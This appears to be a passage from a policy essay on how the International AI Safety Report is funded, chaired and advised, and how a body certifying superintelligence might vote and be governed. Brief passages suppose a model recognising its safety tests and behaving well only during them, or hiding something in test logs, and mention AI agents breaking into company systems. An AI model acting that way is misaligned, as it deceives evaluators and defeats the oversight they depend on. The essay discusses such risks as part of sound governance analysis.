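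The main safeguard is the chair's short term, which limits how long a bad chair would serve. But even a chair who had done well would need the minister to be happy with him if he wanted another year.

There is some evidence that this dependence hasn't mattered much. A Conservative government appointed Bengio in 2023 and a Labour one extended his term in 2025, so he doesn't seem to owe the job to one party's favour. He also doesn't need the job, so a minister's threat not to reappoint him would carry little weight. He co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the scientific panel for the EU's AI Act, chairs the group that advises the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and has held advisory roles with the Canadian government since 2019.

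Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, an essay on how Bengio's roles overlap, raises the possibility that these posts are not separate endorsements of his judgment. When the British government announced Bengio's appointment, it listed his seat on a UN advisory board among his credentials, and later institutions may have relied on the British appointment. The sociologist Robert Merton called this tendency of recognition to attract more recognition the Matthew effect. Kahl admits that the idea is speculative, because outsiders cannot tell independent judgments from institutions copying one another. But if governments choose a certifier partly because other institutions trust him, they could end up with one whom only the first institution examined closely.

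### Two contracts with Mila

The UK government signed its first contract for the Report with Mila on 16 August 2024, for £200,000. Officials awarded it without competition for "technical reasons", explaining only that nobody else could supply the services. They gave price as the award criterion, though it can't have mattered much with a single bidder. The contract covers an interim publication, but the interim report had come out three months earlier, so Mila had presumably done that work under another arrangement or without a signed contract.

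The second contract, for £720,000, ran from June 2025 to March 2026 and was also awarded without competition. It paid Mila to recruit and employ the writers, graphic designers, proofreaders and copyeditors. The description of the work doesn't mention a fee for the chair.

Officials justified the second award mainly by arguing that the writers had to answer to Bengio, and that only his institute, Mila, could make that possible. They added that Mila has the largest concentration of academic researchers in deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, and that Bengio had "tailored the organisation to best complement his research".

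The argument about accountability makes practical sense, because an editor whose writers work for somebody else will struggle to get a chapter rewritten on time. But the arrangement also makes the writers less independent of the chair. A writer who thought he was wrong would be arguing with the person who had chosen her, who had the final say over her text, and whose institute was paying her. That might worry a young researcher who hoped to stay at Mila, though probably not a professor with a permanent job elsewhere.

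The arrangement protects the chair from the government, perhaps better than anything in the Report's rules. If Mila is the only organisation that can do the work, mainly because Bengio is the chair, ministers can't easily replace either of them.

The Procurement Act 2023 requires a conflicts assessment, and the April notice has a "Yes" beside that entry. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology also had to wait eight working days between announcing the award and signing the contract, which gave rival suppliers time to object. These rules were designed to protect taxpayers and competitors, not the readers of a scientific report, and the assessment may have covered only whether the people awarding the contract had ties to Mila.

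Officials haven't published the assessment, so nobody outside government can judge it. Kahl reports that a member of the House of Lords asked them to release it, in full or in summary. The minister replied that the law requires the government only to confirm that officials had made an assessment, which it had already done. The minister didn't say whether a summary would follow. Kahl fairly points out that keeping an assessment confidential doesn't mean none was made, and there may be good reasons to keep personal details private. It is less clear why a one-page summary would be a problem.

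The department that signed the contract no longer exists, so it is also unclear which minister would now answer for it. Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, reported that the department's closure had already led to an urgent question about funding and strategy for AI and science.

The two contracts total £920,000. This excludes the cost of secretariat staff at AISI, so the British government has spent more than that on the Report. In a parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament's page *Artificial Intelligence*, the government presents its role as the Report's secretariat as part of British leadership in AI, and also describes partnerships meant to support economic growth. A host with these aims would want the Report to be well known and might not want it to frighten investors. The safeguard is the chair's control of the text, and outsiders can partly check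 whether it works by reading the Report. The second edition contains material that an investor would find alarming.

### The Alignment Project grant

In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research into making AI systems reliably do what people intend. It started with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, and had £27 million by February 2026. Bengio joined its advisory board, along with the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln and OpenAI board member Zico Kolter. The fund then gave one of its first 60 grants to LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded in June 2025, for a project he leads.

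AISI, which hosts the Report's secretariat, is paying LawZero, the non-profit founded by the Report's chair, Bengio, through a fund that he advises. This affects his financial independence, and it would look bad to a sceptic even if everyone had behaved perfectly. The arrangement was not hidden. AISI publicly describes LawZero as founded by Bengio and lists his project first among three examples of what the fund supports.

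AISI has also explained how it chose the winners from more than 800 applications, which came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, and shortlisted 101. They then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* had set out the two stages for applicants. Fewer than one in 13 applications received funding. A project led by one of the world's most cited scientists would have had a good chance under almost any fair system, but reviewers judging the team's capability would almost certainly have noticed who led it.

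The House of Lords returned to the subject in October 2026, according to Kahl, whose essay is the source for both parliamentary answers. A peer asked what part the advisory board played in funding decisions, how much LawZero received, what interests board members had declared and what recusal rules applied. The government answered that the board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions", but did not address declarations or recusal. It put LawZero's grant at up to £697,756 over 21 months, for staff costs and overheads, and said the money goes to the organisation and not to Bengio personally.

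The sum isn't suspicious. An even split of AISI's whole fund among the 60 projects would have given each £450,000, and LawZero's maximum is about 50% more than that. The UK government had advertised grants of up to £1 million.

The answer about the board is more important and somewhat reassuring. Ministers had previously made the board sound more powerful. At the launch they described the project as "guided by" its advisers, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes it as "led by" them. These descriptions can all be true if the board influences the fund's general direction and other people choose the grants.

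But Kahl points out that a fund's general direction matters too. An adviser who persuades a fund to prioritise a subject helps everyone who works on it, possibly including himself. The government published the first call for applications the day it announced the board, so the members could have influenced that round only if officials had consulted them earlier. It is unclear from the public record whether they did.

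Between July 2025 and February 2026, AISI was choosing the projects to fund while its secretariat staff were helping Bengio finish the second edition of the Report. Each therefore had a reason not to displease the other, though there is no evidence that either acted on it. A published note saying who had declared which interests, and who had stayed out of which decisions, would have taken little effort and answered most of the doubts.

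AI companies also put money into the fund. AISI lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the backers. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, a fifth of the total. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says its money doesn't influence the selection and only increases the number of projects the fund can afford. This is believable, because one of the funded projects belongs to a man who has since encouraged OpenAI's staff to resign.

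### A conflict that ministers did explain

The British government was much more open that same autumn about a conflict of interest at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research and also backs the Alignment Project. On 31 July 2026, officials learned that ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, intended to take a job at Anthropic. In August they agreed with him that he would remain chair but step aside from decisions that could benefit the company.

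Clifford's job became public on 2 September. Two days later, the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the government, calling the situation "a clear conflict of interest" and asking what assessment officials had made. Clifford resigned on 6 September. On 18 September the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), replied, setting out the dates, the original safeguards and stricter ones for the two-month handover. During the handover, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight.

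Clifford's case was more serious than Bengio's. He chaired a body that hands out public money and was joining a company that could profit from it, whereas Bengio only advises a fund and LawZero has no shareholders. Officials could reasonably treat the two differently. But the letter shows that a minister can describe recusal arrangements in public within two weeks of being asked. The answers may have differed because of who asked, since a Commons committee can call ministers to give evidence on camera, and a question in the Lords is easier to answer narrowly.

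The case also shows a limit of recusal, which works when a person's outside interest affects only a few decisions. LawZero's work overlaps with almost everything in the Report about controlling AI, so Bengio would have little left to chair if he recused himself from all the related text.

Kahl's main complaint is that nobody seems responsible for considering how a person's contracts, grants and appointments fit together. Procurement officials examine the contract, grant reviewers examine the application, and whoever makes the appointment considers whether the candidate is suitable. They can all follow their own rules without anyone looking at the combination. Kahl makes the modest request that each institution consider a person's other roles where they are relevant to the job it is giving them, and he doesn't want a global supervisor of experts. He stresses that these are questions for the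 institutions and not allegations against Bengio. British officials may already have considered Bengio's other roles in private, but they haven't said so.

### Larger backers for LawZero

On 16 September 2026 Canada and Germany announced support for LawZero of up to C$300 million, well over a hundred times what Mila received from Britain for the Report. LawZero (2026) used the words "up to" in its press release, but *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), an article in the Canadian technology publication BetaKit, reported that LawZero had "secured" the full amount.

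LawZero plans to spend the money on researchers, an office in Berlin and computing power in Canada. Its main project, Scientist AI, is meant to monitor AI agents and keep them within limits. LawZero says it chose to be a non-profit to insulate itself from market and government pressure. Having no shareholders helps with market pressure, but it is harder to see how that protects LawZero from governments that are now giving it so much money. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, welcomed the investment as a way to build AI "on Canadian terms", according to BetaKit, so at least one donor expects a national benefit.

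It is unclear whether this funding influenced the Report. The announcement came seven months after the second edition, but Canada had signed a letter of intent with LawZero by February, so the talks probably overlapped with the drafting. Canada and Germany both attended the Bletchley summit, so the 2024 rules entitle each to a nominee who comments on the chair's drafts. Outsiders can check the announced amount and LawZero's purpose, but the Report has no published procedure that would have required the chair to tell the other nominees about the talks.

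Bengio's tie to LawZero would be far more troublesome in certification. LawZero exists because he thinks the leading companies haven't found a safe way to build superintelligence, so ruling that they had would weaken the case for funding it, and ruling that they hadn't would strengthen that case. If LawZero's system worked, companies might have to install it or something like it to get their certificates. LawZero might also apply for a certificate, and Bengio would then be judging a system built by the organization he founded.

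Even if Bengio is sincere, a company he had turned down would have no way of telling whether he had decided on the evidence or in the interests of his non-profit, LawZero, and he might not be able to tell either. There is good reason to believe he is sincere. A defender could point out that he started LawZero because he was already worried, and that people who act on their beliefs are usually more trustworthy than people who don't.

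### Whether an opinion disqualifies a judge

The Future of Life Institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which Bengio signed, and was one of LawZero's first donors. Bengio's views have become firmer since he signed. In his September 2026 speech at the UN Security Council, he called for governments to license frontier AI as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and for developers to show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to deploy. He also asked for "true scientific independence from the companies".

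He went further in October in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to fellow researchers published in the newsletter Transformer. He wrote that "we need to slow down" and that the evidence showed that neither the United States, China nor any of the companies was prepared to build AI safely.

That last claim is very close to the question a certifier would have to answer, and it is the best argument for disqualifying him. A company applying for a certificate would be assessed by someone who had already judged against it in print and asked its staff to leave. In most courts, a judge in that position would have to step down, even if she could put her views aside, because the losing side must be able to believe it got a real hearing.

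Bengio also wrote in the letter that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." Read literally, this is a standard no developer could meet, because nobody can show that a risk is zero. He may well have meant it as rhetoric. But how much risk to accept is a political choice, and a certifier who had settled on "none" would be making that choice while appearing to report on the science.

One reason to have him declare such opinions, rather than disqualify him, is that he formed them by studying the subject. The statement he signed also sets conditions for lifting the prohibition, so it doesn't commit him to a permanent one. Disqualifying everyone who signed would also exclude Hinton, Russell and Yao, and consistency would require excluding Narayanan and Kapoor for arguing publicly on the other side. That would leave only people who have never taken a public position, some of them because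 their employers don't let them.

Bengio has also changed his mind before. In the letter, he says he played down colleagues' warnings for years, until ChatGPT convinced him that they were right. He calls this "motivated reasoning" and says he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. Supporters can take this to show that he responds to evidence, while critics can take it to show that a scientist's own research can distort his judgment for years without his noticing. He now does his research at LawZero, and in the same letter he says he has never been more confident of reaching AI that stays under human control.

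Declaring an opinion as public as his would change very little. Tucker and colleagues write of the UN panel's funding that "naming donors is not the same as managing their influence", and the same is true of opinions. Who else takes part in the decision matters more. A declared opinion is good enough for a review of published evidence, because readers can check the sources and 100 other contributors can object, but it isn't enough for someone who decides alone. Bengio would be much less objectionable as one vote among several, alongside people who disagree with him.

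Opinions can also influence a text without making any sentence in it false. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* criticises the UN panel for defining AI as systems that learn from experience, arguing that this wording leaves out the people who build them. It also mentions Bengio's public warnings about AI that acts in ways its designers don't anticipate. The complaint concerns a different body, and Bengio doesn't control its text, which 39 other people worked on. But a declaration of interests wouldn't help a reader judge a definition like this.

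### The other contributors and the companies

The 2024 rules call for openness about the interests of all contributors, of whom there are more than a hundred, including the chair. The second edition names the writers, advisers and reviewers, but nobody appears to have published a register of contributors' interests for any edition, or a record of anyone stepping aside.

A list of names and institutions helps, but it leaves out most of what a reader would want to know. A professor listed under her university could also have a research grant from Google, shares in Nvidia or a consulting contract with a ministry. Many AI academics have such ties, and they are usually harmless. A tie to a company matters more when the professor is drafting the paragraph on whether that company's safeguards work.

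The UN panel handles declarations better than the Report does, at least internally. According to Kahl, officials assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on safeguards, including recusal, where needed. There is no public evidence that anybody collects declarations for the Report.

Companies have a more direct interest in the text. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the draft of the 2026 edition. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also back the Alignment Project, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI have their own agreements with AISI. The writers could ignore the companies' comments, but outsiders can't check how well this safeguard worked.

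Suppose a reviewer at one of these companies had asked the writers to change "the safeguards failed in most tests" to "the safeguards failed in some tests", and had sent unpublished data to support the change. The writers might have been right to accept it, but a reader of the final text would see only "some" and couldn't tell whether the company had corrected an error or softened an embarrassing finding.

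### Whether any finding changed

The ties exist, and disclosure is incomplete. The conflicts assessment is unpublished, the question about recusal is unanswered and the register of interests is missing. There is no evidence that any of this changed a finding in the Report, and neither Kahl nor any writer, adviser or panel member has publicly alleged that it did.

The best evidence that Bengio does not use the Report to promote his own views is the difference between how he speaks and how it reads. He told the Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent". The second edition, which he had approved seven months earlier, says that AI progress could slow or plateau by 2030 and does not advise anyone to slow down. Some of the difference may be because AI agents broke into other companies' systems that summer. But he had already signed a call for a prohibition before the second edition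 came out, and he did not use it to argue for one.

The most suspicious decision is probably the one to narrow the second edition to emerging risks, since LawZero works on loss of control. But the same decision removed copyright and privacy, which probably suited the companies, and left fewer subjects that could embarrass the British government. It fits all three suspicions as well as the innocent explanation that the UN panel was going to cover the other subjects, so someone who starts from the ties can find a motive for nearly anything in the Report.

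Settling the matter would require the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the writers' replies. The IPCC publishes these after each of its climate reports. The Report's writers don't, so if anyone had persuaded them to leave out an inconvenient finding, the public record wouldn't show it.

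## Government nominees and how a divided panel would decide

Members of the advisory panel read the drafts, so they are the outsiders most likely to notice a missing finding, but at present they can only comment. If the Report, or a body modelled on it, ever certified anything, governments would probably want their nominees to have a vote, and the choice of nominees would matter much more.

### Who the nominees are

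The latest membership list on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page dates from 4 July 2025. It has 33 seats, for 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. Australia and the Philippines had not nominated anyone at that point, so the list names 31 people. By employer, they divide roughly like this:

| Employer | Nominees | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, public agencies and international organisations | 20 | Mona Nemer, Canada's chief science advisor; Guillaume Avrin, France's national coordinator for AI; Abby Warren, a lawyer at the US Commerce Department |
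| Universities and research institutes | 7 | Raquel Pezoa, Federico Santa María Technical University, Chile; Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences; Nuria Oliver, ELLIS Alicante, Spain |
| Centres between government, research and industry | 2 | Hammam Riza, KORIKA, Indonesia; Crystal Rugege, Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, Rwanda |
| Companies | 2 | Hiroaki Kitano, Sony, Japan; José Ramón López Portillo, LobsterTel, Mexico |

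Some of these classifications are debatable. Haroon Sheikh, the Dutch nominee, is a research fellow at a council that advises the Dutch government, so he could count as an academic. Yi Zeng is a professor at a state academy and could count as an official. But reclassifying two or three people would still leave most nominees working for the government or organisation that nominated them.

Officials aren't necessarily worse readers. Three of the 20 are chief science advisers, from Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The 20 range in rank from a UN under-secretary-general to an associate project manager in the United Arab Emirates. A junior official who works on AI every day might write better comments than a senior one who doesn't, but would probably find it harder to defy a minister.

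The two company executives are an oddity. In a note to the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) explained that the team had excluded private-sector input to avoid conflicts of interest. Sony's chief technology officer was on the advisory panel at the time, so the exclusion evidently didn't apply to government nominees.

The list also gives the Korean nominee, Lee Kyoung Mu, the Nigerian nominee's job title. The January 2025 edition, *International AI Safety Report*, correctly lists Lee as an engineer at Seoul National University. The error is harmless in a list of advisers, but it suggests that nobody was relying on the list for the advisers' qualifications.

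### How a country picks

The UK government's 2024 rules cover the choice of nominees in one sentence: "Participation in the panel is determined by nominations from nations." No published rule sets qualifications for nominees or requires a government to advertise the seat, explain its choice or keep the same person for any length of time.

The rules are also unclear about whom a nominee speaks for. They call the panel's members "nominated representatives" of their countries, whereas the interim report calls them experts nominated by those countries. A representative may properly follow a government's instructions, but an expert who did so would mislead readers. The UN panel's members have promised not to accept instructions, but the Report's nominees have made no such promise publicly.

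Governments seem to have understood the role differently. Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, is an executive at the state research funder. He told the technology news site Silicon Republic (*'The stakes are high'*, 2025) that he worked as a conduit between the Report and Ireland's AI experts, and he named three professors whose views he had passed on. This is a sensible way for a small country to use one seat. The Philippines nominated someone from outside government, Dominic Ligot of the analytics firm CirroLytix. The telecoms industry magazine SAMENA Trends (2025) nevertheless described the country's ICT department as playing a key role "through its nominee".

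Nominees also change often. Between January and July 2025, the nominees in six of the 33 seats left, and two of those seats were still empty in July. The Australian government later filled its seat with Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency. A scientist who joined halfway through an edition would have had to comment on a draft whose scope others had already discussed. That is a nuisance for the chair, but in certification a government could change its vote by changing its nominee.

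### The printed objections

When the UK government announced the first panel in February 2024, Bengio said of the report that the countries would "all have a hand in its writing", according to the government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. Nobody publishes the countries' comments, so their influence on the text is mostly invisible outside the dissent note.

The May 2024 interim report has a "Differing views" section with two notes, both from Seoighe. In one, he complains that the tone is too negative. He worried that readers would think the outlook for humanity was bleak "no matter what steps are taken", and that policymakers would then take the report less seriously.

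His other note was about missing subjects. He wanted future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the information people rely on, and to consider regulation alongside technical solutions. He also called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission. Read strictly, the dissent procedure doesn't cover missing subjects, but the interim report included the note anyway. This suggests that a nominee who thinks the Report has left something out can have that objection published if the chair is willing.

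Seoighe told Silicon Republic that the team in the UK had dealt with the human rights objection in later versions. He also said that Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist at University College Dublin and one of the three professors, had joined the core writing group, though the January 2025 edition lists her as a senior adviser. An objection from a country with no leading AI company therefore had some effect, which is a point in favour of the advisory model.

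Neither the January 2025 edition nor the 2026 edition lists a "Differing views" section on its contents page. The rules also allow dissent in a footnote, which a contents page wouldn't show, but the only published objections that anyone seems to have discussed are Seoighe's. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues left human rights to other assessments, including the UN panel's. The edition has no separate section for any objection to that decision, from Seoighe or anyone else.

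Both notes came from one nominee. The others may have been happy with the text, or they may equally have got the changes they wanted while it was still a draft. Some may not have read all of it, which cannot be checked because no attendance record or list of comments is public. Their silence is therefore weak evidence of agreement and does not amount to a vote in favour.

### The American refusal

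In 2026 the United States disagreed in a way the rules did not cover. Its nominee for the interim report and the January 2025 edition, which was finished in December 2024 under the Biden administration, was Saif M. Khan of the Commerce Department. By July 2025 the nominee was Warren, the department's deputy general counsel for AI and technology.

According to Bengio, the United States commented on earlier versions of the second edition but declined to sign the final one. Governments don't sign the Report, so he presumably meant that the United States didn't want its name on it. The country is missing from the list of those that nominated panel members. The department has not explained the decision. The administration may have disliked something in the text, or it may have been withdrawing from international projects in general. It had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health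 Organization that January, and in February it voted against the UN panel's membership.

The refusal made almost no difference to the Report. The edition came out before the summit in India, as planned. Its writers included people from Stanford, Harvard and Carnegie Mellon, and the big American AI companies reviewed the draft.

Certification would raise a different problem, because the companies applying would be mostly American and Chinese. If a certificate needed the consent of both governments, each could block the other's companies, and a government that feared losing the race to superintelligence would be tempted to do so regardless of the evidence. If it didn't need their consent, the panel could refuse an American company without any American taking part in the decision. But only the American government could make the company obey, and it could object that it had never agreed to the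 arrangement.

The 2026 episode suggests that the second problem is more likely than it might appear. China's name stayed on the list after the American one was gone, so if the panel had been certifying systems that February, it would have judged American systems with a Chinese nominee and no American one. Any US administration would be very unlikely to accept the result. The episode also shows how easy it is to leave. Within about a year the United States went from full participation to absence, without giving notice or a public reason, and a prohibition on superintelligence would have to survive many changes of government.

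This is a single case, and little was at stake. A government might be more reluctant to give up a seat that came with a vote on its own companies' future. The United States might even stay to keep that vote, but its nominee would then have a strong reason to use it on the companies' behalf.

### Comments and votes

As long as nominees only advise, their quality doesn't matter very much. The chair can ignore a poor comment from a trade official and use a good one from a professor. If a nominee is weak, the Report misses a chance to improve a sentence. The chair also doesn't need to know whether a comment is the nominee's own opinion or her government's, provided the evidence supports it.

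If nominees voted, a trade official's vote would count as much as a professor's, and nobody could set it aside for being badly argued. It would also matter whether nominees decided their own votes or followed their governments' instructions. If they followed instructions, a company that wanted a certificate could ignore the science and lobby 32 governments.

If a seat on the panel came with power, governments would also choose nominees differently, and many would want someone they could rely on. At present they have little reason to care much whom they nominate, which is probably why the list includes a few independent-minded academics. A voting panel would therefore likely be less independent than the current one.

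### A vote with 32 nominees

In a hypothetical vote on whether a company may build a superintelligence, the 32 countries and organisations listed in the second edition would each cast one vote, and each nominee would judge wrongly one time in five.

If the system is unsafe, six or seven nominees will vote for it by mistake on average, but a simple majority requires 17. The chance that exactly *k* nominees are wrong is C(32, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(32−*k*), where C(32, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people from 32. Summing this from *k* = 17 to 32 gives about 0.003%, or one in 30,000. The usual argument for juries, which the Marquis de Condorcet set out in 1785, is likewise that people who are individually unreliable can be very reliable as a group.

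If 12 governments order their nominees to approve the unsafe system, the panel approves it when at least five of the other 20 nominees mistakenly vote for it. On average four do, and the panel approves the system about 37% of the time. Twelve is a plausible number, since the EU and its member states hold seven of the 32 seats, and 17 of the 28 national nominees in the July 2025 list worked for the state.

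If approval takes three quarters of the votes, which is 24, then 12 of the 20 honest nominees have to be wrong for an unsafe system to be approved, and the chance of that falls to about 0.01%. However, this stricter rule also makes safe systems much easier to block. The table shows how often the panel would make the wrong decision in each case.

| System | Instructions from governments | Wrong under a simple majority (17) | Wrong under three quarters (24) |
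|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | None | 0.003% | Almost never |
| Unsafe | 12 nominees must approve | 37% | 0.01% |
| Safe | None | 0.01% | 17% |
| Safe | 12 nominees must refuse | 59% | Always |

If 12 nominees were ordered to refuse a safe system, a panel deciding by simple majority would still approve it about 41% of the time. Under the three-quarters rule, the panel could never approve it, because the other 20 votes would fall short. Nine governments would be enough to block any system indefinitely under that rule.

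The three-quarters rule looks like the better choice because mistakenly approving a superintelligence could be irreversible, while mistakenly refusing one causes delay. But the rule depends on the refused company's government accepting the refusal. If officials in Washington suspected that nine rivals were voting no to hold American companies back, they would have a stronger excuse for leaving than they had in 2026.

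The assumed error rate of one in five may also be too low, since no published rule requires a nominee to know anything about AI. If the nominees did no better than tossing a coin, a simple majority would approve an unsafe system about 43% of the time, even without government interference.

### Why the real errors would be shared

The reassuring numbers in the table depend on errors being independent, meaning that one nominee's mistake makes another's no more likely. AI experts' errors are almost certainly not independent, because they read the same papers, and many of those papers use test results from the same few companies. The Report's nominees have even more in common, because they all comment on one draft written by the chair's team. If that draft omits a crucial study, all 32 may miss it. Nominees who know little about AI will probably defer to the most famous scientist in the room,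 so their votes would repeat that scientist's.

Now suppose, in the same example, that the published evidence about an unsafe system is misleading in one case out of ten, perhaps because the model recognised its safety tests and behaved well during them. Nine out of ten nominees then believe the evidence. In the other cases, each nominee errs about 12% of the time, so each is still wrong one time in five overall.

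The chance that a simple majority approves the unsafe system is now about 10%, roughly 3,000 times higher than before, although no nominee is less accurate. The three-quarters rule hardly helps, because when the evidence is misleading, it misleads about 29 of the 32 nominees. Adding more nominees wouldn't help either, unless they had seen evidence the others hadn't.

A supermajority requirement protects reasonably well against governments that give their nominees orders, but offers almost no protection against a mistake that everyone on the panel shares. Better evidence protects against shared mistakes, but nominees who only read drafts cannot get it.

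### Compared with a chair deciding alone

A chair who was wrong one time in five would approve 20% of unsafe systems and refuse 20% of safe ones. If 32 nominees judged independently, a simple majority of them would be about 6,000 times less likely than the chair to approve an unsafe system. With the shared evidence in the example, the majority would be only half as likely as the chair to do so, the same rate as a chair who was wrong one time in ten.

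Government orders to nominees could make the panel less reliable than the chair deciding alone. With ten nominees under orders to approve, a panel using a simple majority approves an unsafe system about 13% of the time, which is still less often than the chair would. With 11, the figure rises to 23%, and the chair becomes the safer choice. Under the three-quarters rule, it would take 20 such nominees to make the panel worse than the chair at stopping unsafe systems. That rule does less well with safe systems. A panel under no orders refuses them 17% of the time, nearly as often as the chair does, and a single nominee under orders to refuse raises that to about 27%.

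These comparisons treat the chair as one more voter, which slightly understates his role, because he can weigh arguments rather than just count votes. Suppose one nominee, a security researcher, finds signs that a model was hiding something during its tests, and the other 31 think she is reading too much into the logs. To block approval, she would have to persuade eight of them under the three-quarters rule, 15 under a simple majority, or only the chair if he has the final say.

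The chair is also a single person whom a government or company could pressure. Bengio would be hard to pressure, given his reputation and his other posts, but the rules don't guarantee that his successor would be. And if the chair didn't believe the security researcher either, she would get at most a footnote under the present rules.

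## Rules on nomination, money and interests for a certifying role

The security researcher with the worrying logs would have a better chance if the people judging her evidence had nothing to lose by agreeing with her. Voting rules can't guarantee that, because it depends on how the judges were chosen, who pays them, what other jobs they have, and who decides which evidence reaches them.

Nobody has asked the Report's writers to certify anything, and rules strict enough for a certifier would be excessive for a literature review. But if governments ever created a certifying role, they could borrow most of the rules from organisations that have already faced these problems. The IPCC wrote a conflict-of-interest policy after a public row about its chair. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, lets industry scientists attend its meetings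 but not take part in its decisions. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, let its own physicists judge whether its new collider was dangerous. ISO/IEC 17065 sets the international standard for organisations that certify products.

### Choosing and dismissing the judges

No one with a stake in a certification decision should choose who makes it. At present, a British minister chooses the Report's chair, and governments choose the advisory panel.

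An open call for nominations weakens that link. When IARC (2018) was choosing experts to revise its rules, it considered self-nominations and nominations from interested organisations, and screened everyone for conflicts of interest. At the IPCC, both governments and observer organisations can nominate authors, and an elected leadership body called the Bureau selects them, according to the UK government's *Contributing to the IPCC*.

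A certifier could let anyone, including governments, nominate candidates, and have a small selection committee choose among them and publish its reasons. National science academies could choose the committee. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of such academies, asked the world's academies to suggest people for a review of the IPCC, and its board picked 12 of them. No single government or company controls all the academies, though some are state bodies and so not perfectly independent. Academies also tend to honour people late in their careers, who may know less about current AI systems than a young engineer does.

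IARC also publishes the names of likely working group members about two months before a meeting so that outsiders can report undisclosed conflicts, according to its *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019). Under a similar rule at the UN, Ukraine could have objected to the Russian member while someone still had to answer the complaint. However, governments will feel less committed to the result of an open call. A government whose candidate was not chosen might reject the certifier altogether, which would be a serious loss if that government were American or Chinese.

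The length of the term matters too. Until 2010 an IPCC chair could serve two terms, or about 12 years. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) called this too long for a field "as dynamic and contested as climate change" and recommended limiting the chair to one assessment. Rajendra Pachauri, who was already in his second term as chair, welcomed the review but declined to resign, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC in for change of climate*. His refusal was understandable, since governments had elected him under the old rules, but it shows why a term limit should exist before anyone holds the post.

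The reviewers mainly wanted fresh perspectives. In certification, a single term would also stop a government from rewarding a friendly judge with a second one. But a judge's knowledge can go out of date during a long term. Someone who started a five-year term in late 2021 would have taken the job a year before ChatGPT came out. Staggering the terms so that a fifth of the seats changed every year would help.

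The Report's rules don't cover dismissal. A certifier's rules should list the grounds, such as hiding an interest or taking instructions from a government, and leave the decision to people who neither fund the certifier nor apply to it for certification. Britain has a similar safeguard for the Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes official economic forecasts that can embarrass the government. Under a 2011 act, the Chancellor can't dismiss its chair without the consent of a committee of MPs. An international certifier could instead require two thirds of the other members to agree. A lazy or mediocre member would probably stay until the end of the term, but that is a smaller drawback than having members who fear dismissal.

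### Paying for the work

In March 2015 an IARC working group classified glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, as probably carcinogenic to humans. In November 2017 two Republican chairmen on the House Science Committee (2017) wrote to the agency's director about "data deletion, manipulation, and potential conflicts of interest" in that work. Biesecker then reported for the Associated Press that Republican lawmakers were threatening to cut off US funding for the agency over the finding.

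The lawmakers had a scientific argument, because the US Environmental Protection Agency had reviewed glyphosate separately and disagreed with IARC. Funders should be able to complain about a dishonest process, but they can describe almost any unwelcome finding as the result of one, so complaints have to be handled separately from funding.

IARC's budget gives it some protection against the loss of any one funder. Its member states share 70% of the regular budget equally and split the other 30% on a scale based on the World Health Organization's, according to IARC's *Assessed Contributions and Core Voluntary Contributions from Participating States in 2026–2027*. IARC's *Status of Collection of Assessed Contributions and CVCA from Participating States* (2026) lists the American contribution for 2026 as about €1.7 million out of €25.7 million, or 6.6%. That is a little over twice what Sweden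 pays, although the American economy is more than 40 times larger. If the United States stopped paying, IARC would keep over nine tenths of its dues. If Britain stopped paying for the Report, by contrast, the Report would lose its secretariat at AISI and its contracts for writers, such as the two with Mila.

Sharing the cost among countries doesn't ensure that they pay on time, and IARC still has this problem after decades. On 20 February 2026 the United States owed it about €4.5 million, made up of its 2026 dues and €2.8 million from earlier years. IARC's figures don't include reasons for late payment, and Spain was also behind, so the debt isn't evidence that the United States was punishing the agency for a finding. According to IARC's minutes, a working group told its governing council in May that the agency needed more predictable funding, further in advance, with less of it short-term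 and tied to particular projects.

Governments could fund a certifier by committing money for five years to a common fund, with no contributor providing more than a tenth. The certifier could keep a year's costs in reserve. A government that thought the process was corrupt could demand an outside review, but it would have to keep paying in the meantime. The 2010 review of the IPCC is a good model for such a review. It cost about $950,000, with contributions from seven governments and two UN bodies, and the reviewers finished within six months of the request.

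Capping each funder's share at one tenth would require at least ten willing funders, and negotiations among them may take years. The certifying body would also need more money than IARC, which collects roughly $30 million a year in dues and doesn't have to test AI models. Those dues are three times the budget of the American testing institute but well under half of AISI's.

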